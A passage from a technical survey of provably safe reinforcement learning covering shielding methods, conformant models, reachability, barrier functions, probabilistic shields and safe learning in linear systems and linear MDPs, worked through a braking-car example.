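3. The real next state $s_{t+1}$ is one of those that the model considers possible, so $s_{t+1} \in F(s_t,a_t)$. It is therefore in $C$, and hence safe.

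The proof makes no assumption about the learner. The policy can be an untrained neural network that acts at random, and the reward can even favour crashing.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows what these sets look like. The state is the gap $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2B)$ to stop, so the invariant set is

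$$C = \left\{ (d,v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2B} \right\}$$

Fulton and Platzer use essentially this condition in one of their car models. With $B = 8$ m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. Full braking keeps the car in $C$ because the stopping distance and the gap shrink by the same amount, so the spare distance $d - v^2/(2B)$ stays constant. Any gentler action reduces it. If the shield checks every 0.1 seconds, it lets the car hold 20 m/s only when the gap is at least 27 m, because the car travels 2 m before the next check.

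### Exact and conformant models

In the theory of MDPs, knowing the transitions means knowing every probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The induction needs much less, because it uses the model only in step 3, where the real next state has to be in $F(s,a)$. A model with this property is called conformant. It can be far simpler than the machine, provided that it covers both the system's randomness and the designer's ignorance. For example, "The brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s²" is a conformant description of a car's brakes if it is true, although it contains no probabilities or tyre physics.

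Conformance alone is easy to achieve, because a model in which anything can happen is always conformant, but $\varphi$ then permits no actions. In Heaven or Hell, a designer who does not know where "go" leads has to include both destinations in the model, so the shield blocks "go" forever, even in Heaven. The difficulty is finding a model that is conformant but narrow enough to permit useful actions.

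Some systems have no useful conformant model. A normally distributed disturbance has no largest value, so no finite bound covers it. Krasowski and colleagues say that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances are unbounded, and recommend probabilistic methods where designers cannot enclose the errors in a set.

Engineers can test whether a model conforms to the real system, but they cannot prove that it does. Krasowski and colleagues refer to conformance-checking techniques, which ensure that a model covers the recorded behaviour of a real system. A single recorded transition outside $F(s,a)$ shows that the model is wrong, but the records of a well-driven car, like the data for checking a simulator, contain few emergency stops on wet roads. The run-time check also needs the current state, so the errors of the car's sensors must stay within known bounds.

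### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 26 m, and the learner proposes to accelerate. The shield has to turn this proposal into an approved action. Krasowski and colleagues sort existing methods into three groups by how the shield makes this change.

In action replacement, the shield discards the agent's proposed action and executes either a failsafe action, here full braking, or an action drawn at random from $A_\varphi(s)$. A failsafe controller is the only practical option when computing all of $A_\varphi(s)$ takes too long.

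Action projection executes the approved action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a'} \; \text{dist}(a, a') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,a') = 1$$

For the car this means braking at about 4 m/s², the gentlest braking that keeps it in $C$. The car then has no spare distance, and only full braking is acceptable at the next check. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. Projection often puts the system on the border of the safe set, where few approved actions remain, and small numerical errors can leave the optimisation problem with no solution.

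Action masking applies $\varphi$ before the learner chooses. With a finite list of actions, the shield sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Checking every action takes time in proportion to the number of actions. Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the full range of actions into the approved range, but their method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The car does not meet this requirement. If it can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the centre of its full range is braking at 3 m/s², which the shield does not approve.

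The induction covers all three methods, so the choice between them affects only how well the agent learns. With replacement and projection, the action that the shield executes can differ from the one the agent proposed. A designer can train the agent on either action, and can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes.

### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated control tasks. The first was balancing an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and one action. The second was stabilising a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, which has six state variables and two actions and was subject to small random disturbances. They used five common deep reinforcement learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000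 on the quadrotor. All the shields for a task used the same invariant set.

No shielded agent violated the constraint. Differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor than on the pendulum. The table shows average results from 30 quadrotor episodes after training, for agents that learned from their proposed actions without a penalty. Replacement means substituting a random approved action, and the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the shield changed the action.

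| Algorithm | No shield: reward | No shield: violation rate | Replacement: reward | Replacement: intervention rate | Projection: reward | Projection: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.52 |

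Replacement earned more reward than projection in three of these four cases, and also with DQN (−0.05 against −0.09). Masking gave TD3 its best result (−0.16) but did worse than both other methods with continuous PPO (−0.43). Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because of these results and because it was the easiest to implement for continuous actions. They would use projection mainly where engineers already have a suitable controller formulation.

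Results also depended on how the agent learned from interventions. With continuous PPO and random replacement, a penalty for triggering the shield raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the intervention rate from 0.23 to 0.10. When the agent instead learned from the replaced action as if it had chosen it, the shield ended up intervening in 86% of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, and the shield's substitutions break that assumption.

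These numbers measure how much shielding lowers performance when the model is right. The simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the researchers used to compute the invariant set, so the zero violations confirm that the software works but don't show whether a real quadrotor would conform to the model. The unshielded discrete PPO agent also had no violations in its 30 episodes and earned a slightly higher reward than its shielded counterparts in the table. But it had no safety guarantee, and Krasowski and colleagues report that the unshielded algorithms violated the constraint during training.

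The shield has to stay on after training. The SAC agent with projection still proposed a rejected action in about half of its steps, and without the shield, the quadrotor would execute those actions.

### Where the safety function comes from

A single inequality describes the car's invariant set, but the invariant sets of most machines have to be computed. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning among 620 search results, and much of the difference between these papers is in how they obtain $\varphi$.

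Model checking works on a finite abstraction of the environment. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never enters the junction while the light is red". Software translates the specification into an automaton and looks for actions that can never lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding in this form in 2018.

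Reachability analysis works on continuous motion. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs method treats the disturbance as an opponent and computes, usually on a grid, the states from which the controller can avoid danger even under the worst disturbance. Set-based reachability starts from a set of possible current states and computes a simple shape, such as a polytope, that encloses everywhere a proposed action could take the system next. The action passes if the whole shape lies inside the safe region.

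A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the invariant set and zero on its border. The rule for an approved action limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ cannot decrease on the border. For the car, the spare distance $h = d - v^2/(2B)$ works. Its rate of change is $-v(1 + a/B)$, where $a$ is the acceleration, so a moving car has to brake at the full rate $B$ when $h = 0$. The rule permits acceleration far from the border.

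*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes model predictive shielding, which avoids computing $C$ in advance. At every step, the shield predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, then simulates a backup controller, such as one that brakes to a halt, from that state for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated machine comes safely to rest, the state counts as recoverable and the agent may go ahead; otherwise the backup controller takes over. The recoverable states serve as $C$ in the induction because the backup controller never leaves them.

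| Method | What the designer has to know | How the cost grows with the number of state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of everything relevant to safety | The number of states grows exponentially, and building the automaton can take exponential time in that number |
| Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability | The equations of motion and bounds on the disturbances | Exponentially; infeasible beyond about four variables |
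| Set-based reachability | The equations of motion and bounds on the disturbances and the initial state | Polynomially for most types of shape |
| Control barrier function | Equations in which the action enters linearly, bounds on the disturbances, and a valid $h$ | Each check is cheap, but finding $h$ can take exponential time |
| Model predictive shielding | An accurate simulator and a backup controller | One simulated run per check, with no exponential growth |

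The limit of about four variables excludes even the planar quadrotor, which has six. Methods that scale better have other limitations. Set-based reachability cannot represent arbitrary safe regions, and model predictive shielding treats a state as safe only if its backup controller can bring the machine to safety from there. If the backup controller only brakes, a car that is too close to stop but could still swerve is treated as unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues note that few papers deal with complicated nonlinear machines with many state variables, and that real-world applications are limited.

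### When the brakes are worse than the model

A shield built for braking at 8 m/s² lets the car come within 25 m of the obstacle at 20 m/s before it orders full braking. On a wet road, the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², and the car needs $20^2/(2 \times 6) = 33.3$ m. It hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 25} = 10 \text{ m/s}$$

The shield worked as designed. The proof fails at step 3 because the real next state lies outside $F(s,a)$. The model predicts that full braking preserves the spare distance, but on the wet road the car loses 25 cm of it for every metre it travels. Once the car has left $C$, the safety function allows no action, and although braking immediately is still the best response, it is not enough.

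An agent that always kept 40 m away would have survived the same error. Rewarding a learner for arriving early encourages it to use all the room the shield allows, so it is likely to be near the border of $C$ when the road turns wet.

The obvious remedy is to assume the worst braking the car could have. The table shows the drawbacks of this assumption. The last column assumes that cars 5 m long travel at 20 m/s in one lane, each a full stopping distance behind the car ahead.

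| Assumed braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed with 25 m clear | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s | 2,400 |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 17 m/s | 1,880 |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 14 m/s | 1,310 |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 7 m/s | 350 |

Assuming braking weak enough to cover wet roads reduces traffic by about a fifth. Assuming braking of only 1 m/s² to cover ice as well reduces it by 85%, even on dry days. If the designer assumed no braking at all, the shield would approve only standing still. Krasowski and colleagues similarly warn that an agent behind an overcautious safety function may wait at the side of the road forever.

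### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer want the agent to guard against the worst case only for as long as necessary. Their method starts with a set of candidate models, each with a machine-checked proof that its controller is safe. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, a monitor checks whether each candidate allows what happened, and the agent discards those that don't.

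With candidate braking rates of 8, 6 and 4 m/s², the car at first keeps a distance of 50 m, which the weakest brakes require. If it then brakes hard and slows at 8 m/s², this rules out the other two candidates and 25 m is enough. An active version of the algorithm favours safe actions that help distinguish the candidates. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes a false candidate from the accurate one, the probability that the false candidate remains tends to zero.

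The method caused no crashes over 1,000 training episodes of simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. It also collected more reward than an earlier method, which crashed 204 times.

The safety theorem assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model and that this model stays accurate. In the experiment, the unknown factor was constant within each episode. A road that turns wet halfway through a journey breaks the second assumption. By then the car has discarded the candidate of 6 m/s², and the error in the 8 m/s² candidate shows up only when the car next brakes hard, possibly 25 m from an obstacle. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates when the agent moves on to a new subtask, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing. This would help on a wet road only if the car received a signal that the surface had changed. The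 method also requires that some action is always safe under all the remaining candidates, which is harder to satisfy when the designer includes more of them.

A model ensemble applies the same idea to learned models. Engineers train several neural networks to predict the next state, and the shield approves an action only if it is safe under all of their predictions. Disagreement between the networks is a useful sign that data are scarce. The proof requires the real outcome to lie within the range of the predictions, but training does not ensure this. Networks trained only on data from dry roads can all wrongly predict braking at 8 m/s² on a wet road. Gaussian-process shields replace the ensemble with a statistical error bound, which depends on assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are.

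### Allowing a small probability of failure

Worst-case reasoning treats a one-in-a-million outcome like a likely one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a limit $p$. Their method first computes $\beta(s)$, the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

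$$\beta(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

Value iteration, the usual way to solve this equation, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that returns an upper bound.

The shield then gives the agent a risk budget $q$, which starts at $p$. With every action, the agent also assigns a budget $q(s')$ to each state that might follow, under two conditions:

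$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

The first condition means that the expected budget never increases. The second forces the budget to be 1 in any unsafe state. The probability of reaching such a state therefore cannot exceed the initial budget $p$.

Suppose the car has a risk budget of 1% and chooses a road that is wet with probability 0.1. It can assign a budget of 8% to the wet case and 0.2% to the dry one, because $0.1 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.002 = 0.0098$, which is below 0.01. A shield that tolerated no risk would have to reject this road.

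Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a media-streaming task and several grid games, the largest a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every environment. It also collected more reward than two standard constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

The method reduces excess caution, but it relies on the model more heavily than an ordinary shield does. It requires a finite number of states and the probabilities of all transitions that affect safety, whereas the induction needed only a list of possible outcomes. If the road in the example is wet with probability 0.2, the same budgets add up to a risk of 1.76%, well over the limit. A small error in the probability, however, causes only a small excess of risk. Where engineers have to estimate the probabilities by running the machine,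 it can violate the constraint while they collect the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that a policy already known to be safe could collect the data.

### Better recovery with the same model

Predictive shields have a different weakness. Their backup controller ignores the task. Banerjee and colleagues describe a robot that must pass through rotating gates in two circular walls. Whenever it gets close to a wall, the shield takes over and the backup controller brakes hard, away from the wall. The robot rarely gets through the first gate, so it never learns to reach the goal.

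The dynamic version replaces the backup controller's action with one from a short search. The planner considers only recoverable states and looks for the sequence of actions with the highest estimated reward, using the learner's value estimates beyond the end of the search. If it finds no sequence that stays within recoverable states, the original backup controller takes over. The induction therefore still applies.

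In the hardest version of the gates task, with one of the two robot types tested, interventions per episode fell from 240 to 24 and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Across all eight tasks with moving obstacles, the average number of interventions fell from about 90 to 21.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the five steps used in the experiments, $\gamma^n$ is still 0.59, and the time needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with $n$. Each planning step took 0.4 seconds on average in unoptimised Python, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

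Banerjee and colleagues state that their method needs a deterministic model with perfect information, although other researchers have extended predictive shielding to random dynamics. A better recovery plan does not help if the model overestimates the braking force. On the wet road, the simulated car stops just short of the obstacle, so the shield approves the approach, and the real car still reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s.

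## Linear dynamics and linear Markov decision processes

A designer who does not know the transitions may still know their general form. In the wet-road example, the brakes delivered three quarters of the deceleration that the shield's model predicted. If the designer knows only that the car slows in proportion to the brake command, the agent can estimate the ratio from gentle braking and calculate the distance an emergency stop needs. Linear structure reduces the environment to a list of unknown numbers, which the agent can estimate from safe actions.

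Researchers use the word "linear" for two different assumptions. Control engineers assume linear dynamics,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action, $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices of fixed but unknown numbers. Learning theorists assume a linear MDP,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s')$$

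where the designer supplies $\phi$, a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe each state and action. The learner does not know the functions $\mu_i$. Papers on safety usually assume that the reward and the safety cost are linear in the same features.

### Why one assumption does not imply the other

Linear dynamics describe many simple mechanical systems well. Over a short time step, a car's speed and its gap to an obstacle change linearly with its current speed and acceleration, even though its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. The assumption fails when the tyres reach the limit of their grip, because braking harder no longer slows the car any faster. Air resistance also violates the assumption because it grows with the square of speed.

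In a linear MDP, the states can be anything, including positions in a board game, because only the transition probabilities have to be linear. Every next-state distribution is a weighted combination of the same $d$ building blocks $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$, and the current state and action affect only the weights. A model of a car might use three building blocks, "in lane", "over the line" and "in the ditch". If the car stays in its lane, its exact position there at the next step cannot depend on its current position in the lane, unless the designer adds building blocks for different positions.

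Any finite MDP is a linear MDP if it has enough features. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (Wang, Yan and Fan, 2022) shows this by giving each state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With 100 states and 4 actions, this takes 400 features. These features represent the MDP exactly, but data about one pair don't help estimate any other.

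A linear control system, by contrast, is not in general a linear MDP with few features. Each state and action shifts the same noise distribution to a new centre, $Ax + Bu$. Any finite set of copies with different centres is linearly independent, because a shift multiplies the distribution's Fourier transform by a complex exponential, and different exponentials are linearly independent. An exact linear MDP therefore needs at least as many features as there are possible centres. If the centres lie between −0.7 and 0.7 in steps of 0.001, it needs at least 1,401 features, and for a continuous range no finite number is enough. A moderate number of features can approximate the transitions closely when the noise is broad and smooth, but the theorems below assume an exact fit.

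### Leaving room for unknown parameters

A system with one state variable shows how a controller can stay safe before it knows the dynamics. Let

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where $a$ is within 0.1 of 1.1, the disturbance satisfies $|w_t| \le 0.2$, and the state must satisfy $|x_t| \le 1$. Left alone, the system tends to drift away from zero. The worst case for the next state is

$$|x_{t+1}| \;\le\; |1.1x_t + u_t| + 0.1|x_t| + 0.2$$

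The controller must therefore keep the predicted state within a tighter limit, $|1.1x_t + u_t| \le 0.8 - 0.1|x_t|$. At $x_t = 1$, for example, the limit is 0.7, so any action between −1.8 and −0.4 is safe, but a motor with a maximum force of 0.3 could not guarantee that the system stays within its limits. The safety argument is the same induction as for a shield, with a conformant model that includes every possible value of $a$ and $w_t$.

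As data narrow the range of $a$, the controller can relax the limit. With $a$ known to within 0.01, the limit at $|x_t| = 1$ rises from 0.7 to 0.79. The 0.2 allowance for the disturbance remains, however much the agent learns.

Learning is slow when the controller keeps the state very close to zero. Suppose the true value of $a$ is 1.1, the disturbance is uniformly distributed, and the controller always plays $u_t = -1.1x_t$. Each state is then just the last disturbance, and a least-squares estimate of $a$ needs about 10,000 steps to reach a standard error of 0.01. Adding a random push of up to 0.5 in either direction is still safe and cuts this to about 1,400 steps, but it makes the average squared distance from zero seven times as large. If the effect of the action is also unknown, random pushes become essential, because data from a controller that always plays $u_t = -Kx_t$ can identify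 only the combined effect $A - BK$, not $A$ and $B$ separately.

In *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, Li, Das and colleagues (2021) extend this method to many state variables. In a linear quadratic regulator, the dynamics are linear, and the controller minimises a quadratic cost that penalises control effort and distance from a target. The constrained version adds limits on the state and the action. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone holding its position in the wind. Their theory covers safe operation near the target, but flying there from a distant starting point needs another method.

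Their algorithm tightens the constraints to allow for estimation error, its own exploratory noise and, by a small amount, approximations in the policy. Policy updates also need an allowance, because switching abruptly between two policies can violate a constraint even if each is safe when used from the start. This can happen because the state carries over the effects of earlier actions. The algorithm therefore moves gradually from the old policy to the new one through an intermediate policy that is safe under both estimates.

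The guarantee requires the designer to know in advance a set that contains the true $A$ and $B$ and is small enough that one linear controller stabilises every system in it. Some linear policy must also satisfy the constraints with a margin larger than the initial allowance for parameter error. In the scalar example, if $a$ could differ from 1.1 by more than 0.8, no action at $|x_t| = 1$ would be safe for every possible value of $a$. If the set is too large but a safe policy is available, Li and colleagues suggest collecting data with that policy first.

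### Regret for the constrained regulator

The algorithm of Li and colleagues has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from balancing the regret from exploration against the regret from the safety buffer. Exploring for about $T^{2/3}$ steps adds a roughly constant amount of regret per step and leaves an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{T^{2/3}} = T^{-1/3}$. The safety buffer is proportional to that error, so it adds about $T \times T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$ regret over the remaining steps. Without constraints, the best rate is $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 at the $T^{2/3}$ rate and 1,000 at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

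For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, two actions and upper and lower limits on each, however, the dimension-dependent factor in the bound is about 2,000. Even with the hidden constants set to one, the bound on the average loss takes nine billion steps to fall below one unit per step, or nearly three years at 100 steps per second. The safety guarantee applies from the first step, so the slow rate affects only performance.

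Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret for systems with one state variable and one action. They also use a stronger baseline than the best safe linear controller, which can perform poorly because it has to react symmetrically even when the limits are asymmetric. Their baseline controllers are linear until the expected next state would leave the safe region, and then aim for its edge. The safety constraint applies to the expected next state, so the noise can be unbounded. But when a controller aims exactly for the edge and the noise is symmetric, the actual state lands outside the safe region half the time, so the designer has to set the limit some distance short of the real danger.

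*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) obtains $\sqrt{T}$ regret in several dimensions by requiring each constraint to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. At the start of each phase, the algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under an optimistic estimate, then mixes it with a known safe policy until the constraint holds under a pessimistic estimate. It needs no separate exploration phase after initialisation.

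Small risks at each step add up, so keeping the chance that a given constraint ever fails below 5% over 10,000 steps requires $\delta$ to be about five in a million. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the constrained quantity must then stay within 23% of its limit, compared with 43% for $\delta = 0.01$. If real gusts are more extreme than a Gaussian distribution predicts, the true risk is higher.

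| Result | Dimensions | Disturbance | What has to stay within limits | Regret | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any | Bounded | Every state and action | $T^{2/3}$ | Best safe linear controller |
| Schiffer and Janson | One | May be unbounded | The expected next state | $\sqrt{T}$ | Best truncated linear controller |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Any | Gaussian | State and action, with probability $1-\delta$ at each step | $\sqrt{T}$ | Best linear controller under the same constraints |

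Hutchinson and colleagues cite no result better than $T^{2/3}$ for hard constraints in several dimensions.

### When the dynamics are slightly curved

Suppose the scalar system has an extra term, $0.4x_t^2$, that the designer left out of the model. At $x_t = 1$ the controller aims for a next state of 0.7, as the analysis allows. If $a$ is 1.2 and the disturbance is 0.2, the linear part brings the next state to exactly 1, and the extra term raises it to 1.4.

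Data from cautious operation are unlikely to reveal the error. Under the controller $u_t = -1.1x_t$, a system that starts at zero stays within 0.25 of zero, even with the extra term and the worst disturbances. In that range the term is at most 0.025, an eighth of the largest disturbance, so a linear model fits the data well.

The method allows for any bounded disturbance, so a designer who knows a bound on the term can treat the term as part of the disturbance. On the safe region the term is at most 0.4, so raising the disturbance bound from 0.2 to 0.6 restores the guarantee. The controller then has to keep the predicted state within 0.3 instead of 0.7 at the edge. In this example, the method can handle unmodelled effects of up to 0.7. The dynamics therefore do not have to be exactly linear, provided that the designer's bound holds in states the machine has not yet visited.

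### Safe exploration in a linear MDP

Amani and colleagues apply their limit $\tau$ to the safety cost of each action in a linear MDP. The cost is $c(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \gamma^* \rangle$, where the parameter $\gamma^*$ is unknown and the agent observes the cost with some noise. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration), starts from the known safe action in each state.

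At each episode the algorithm estimates the cost parameter by least squares and draws a confidence set around the estimate $\hat\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, \nu : \|\nu - \hat\gamma\|_{\Lambda} \le \beta \,\} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi_j \phi_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space, $\lambda$ is a small regularisation constant, and $\beta$ sets the size of the set. The norm is $\|\nu\|_\Lambda = \sqrt{\nu^\top \Lambda \nu}$, so the set is narrow in directions with plenty of data. The agent then allows only those actions whose cost would be acceptable for every parameter in the set:

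$$\langle \phi(s,a), \hat\gamma \rangle + \beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} \;\le\; \tau$$

These actions form an inner approximation of the true safe set. If $\gamma^*$ lies in $\mathcal{C}$, the left-hand side is at least the true cost, so every allowed action is safe. The cost of the safe action is already known, so the algorithm estimates only the part of $\gamma^*$ perpendicular to that action's features.

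For example, let a car's known safe speed have a cost of 0.2, and let extra speed $y$ add $\gamma y$, with $\tau = 0.5$. Take $\beta = 3$, and let $\Lambda = 1 + \sum y^2$ be the data on extra speed. The agent may choose

$$y \;\le\; \frac{0.3}{\hat\gamma + 3/\sqrt{\Lambda}}$$

Before any data arrive, $\hat\gamma$ is 0 and the limit on $y$ is 0.1. If the true slope is 0.4 and the estimates follow it closely, the limit rises to 0.43 when $\Lambda$ reaches 100 and to 0.70 at 10,000. The true safe limit is 0.75.

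The agent can approach this limit because it can choose intermediate speeds. Amani and colleagues assume that every point on the line between any action's features and those of the safe action is the feature vector of some action. Without these intermediate actions, they show, an agent may play the known safe action forever even though another safe action earns more. This happens when every state-action pair has its own separate feature. With the $\beta$ from the theorem, the uncertainty about an untried pair is always too large for SLUCB-QVI to allow it, so the algorithm only plays the known safe actions.

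Within the allowed set, the agent chooses optimistically, adding a bonus of $\kappa\beta\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ to the estimated total reward of each action. The factor

$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\tau - \tau_0} + 1$$

where $\tau_0$ is the cost of the known safe action, is 1 in the unconstrained version. The bonus has to be larger here because the best action may still lie outside the allowed set. The agent can then go only part of the way towards it, and the bonus has to make up for the lost reward. For episodes of 100 steps and a gap of 0.3, $\kappa$ is about 670.

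With high probability, the regret is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ after $T$ actions and there are no violations. Only the regret bound depends on linear transitions. The safety proof uses the linear cost and the known safe action in every state, so it would hold under any transitions that leave those two assumptions true. But a car that is too close to stop has no safe action, so the model excludes such states. The designer has to define the cost so that the car reaches its limit while it can still brake. For algorithms that limit the total cost over an episode, such as Kitamura and colleagues' OPSE-LCMDP, safety also depends on linear transitions.

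Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on random synthetic problems with five features, three-step episodes and a cost limit of 0.5, averaging over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. It never violated the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm that subtracted a penalty for cost from its reward did violate it. Larger penalties made violations less frequent but also lowered the reward. The regret theorem explains little of this performance, because its bound is at least 130,000 even without constants and logarithms, while the largest possible total reward is 30,000. Amani and colleagues also treated $\beta$ as a tuning parameter, so the formal guarantee does not cover their experiments.

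Amani and colleagues tested a randomised version of their algorithm on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent tries to cross ice without falling into holes. It performed about as well as an earlier method in which a teacher intervenes. To obtain the features, they solved linear equations based on the game's transition probabilities, which a real learner would not know. The constraint capped the expected probability of moving into danger at 0.1 per step. An agent that spent 20 steps at this limit would have an 88% chance of moving into danger at least once.

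### Fewer samples from a generative model

With a generative model, linear structure cuts the amount of data needed. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, choose a small set of state-action pairs, roughly $d$ of them, whose features cover the feature space well. They sample only those pairs and use regression to predict the rest. The totals are

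$$\text{relaxed: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad \text{strict: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and neither bound depends on the number of states. For relaxed feasibility, the earlier example with $10^{10}$ states needed $4 \times 10^{15}$ calls, or 127 years at a million calls per second. With 50 features, the new bound reduces this to $2.5 \times 10^9$ calls, or 42 minutes. Strict feasibility with $\zeta = 1$ takes about three days. As before, these figures omit constants and logarithms.

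The saving depends on having few features. For the small example with 400 state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, the linear bound for relaxed feasibility is lower than the ordinary one only with six or fewer features. Regression also adds a new risk, because its predictions for most pairs depend entirely on the features being right. The ordinary method avoids this by sampling every pair, including the dangerous ones.

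### How wrong features affect reward

Wang and colleagues assume that the features are known, as most of this literature does, and note that in practice engineers usually learn them from data. They also prove what happens when the features are slightly wrong. Let $\xi$ be the largest error of the best linear model, measured for each state and action by adding up the absolute errors in all the next-state probabilities. The loss in value then grows by at most

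$$\frac{22\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $2{,}200\,\xi$. Values cannot exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once $\xi$ exceeds about 0.0045. More data do not reduce this loss.

An online learner has the same problem. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that does not need to know the size of the error. However, its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes times the larger of that error and a tolerance the user chooses. The guarantee therefore permits a constant average loss per episode, which is small if the error is small.

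Typical performance can be much better than these worst cases. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tested two algorithms in a simulated environment that diverted up to 40% of the transition probability to arbitrary states. The algorithms still collected a reasonable amount of reward, but the experiment had no safety constraint.

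### How wrong features affect safety

Wrong features can invalidate the whole safety guarantee. The proof for SLUCB-QVI starts by assuming that the confidence set contains the true cost parameter, but no such parameter exists if the cost is not linear in the features.

Return to the car, and suppose that extra speed $y$ really adds $y^2$ to the cost, with $y$ at most 0.8. The true safe limit is then 0.55. The car spends 10,000 steps in heavy traffic, where it can never go above $y = 0.1$. At that speed the extra cost is 0.01, so the agent estimates a slope of 0.1, and its data measure $\Lambda$ is 101. When the road clears, the agent's formula allows

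$$y \;\le\; \frac{0.3}{0.1 + 3/\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.75$$

The true cost at this speed is about 0.77, over the limit of 0.5. With more time in traffic, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong slope and the agent allows even higher speeds.

If the designer knows that some linear function is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost for every action, they can repair the method by adding $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ to $\beta$ after $n$ observations and lowering the limit $\tau$ by $\varepsilon$. In this example, the best straight line misses the true curve by up to 0.11. With the repair, the car's maximum speed when the road clears is $y = 0.13$, and more driving at 0.1 would never raise this maximum above 0.16. The agent is safe again, but it gives up most of the speed that would have been safe.

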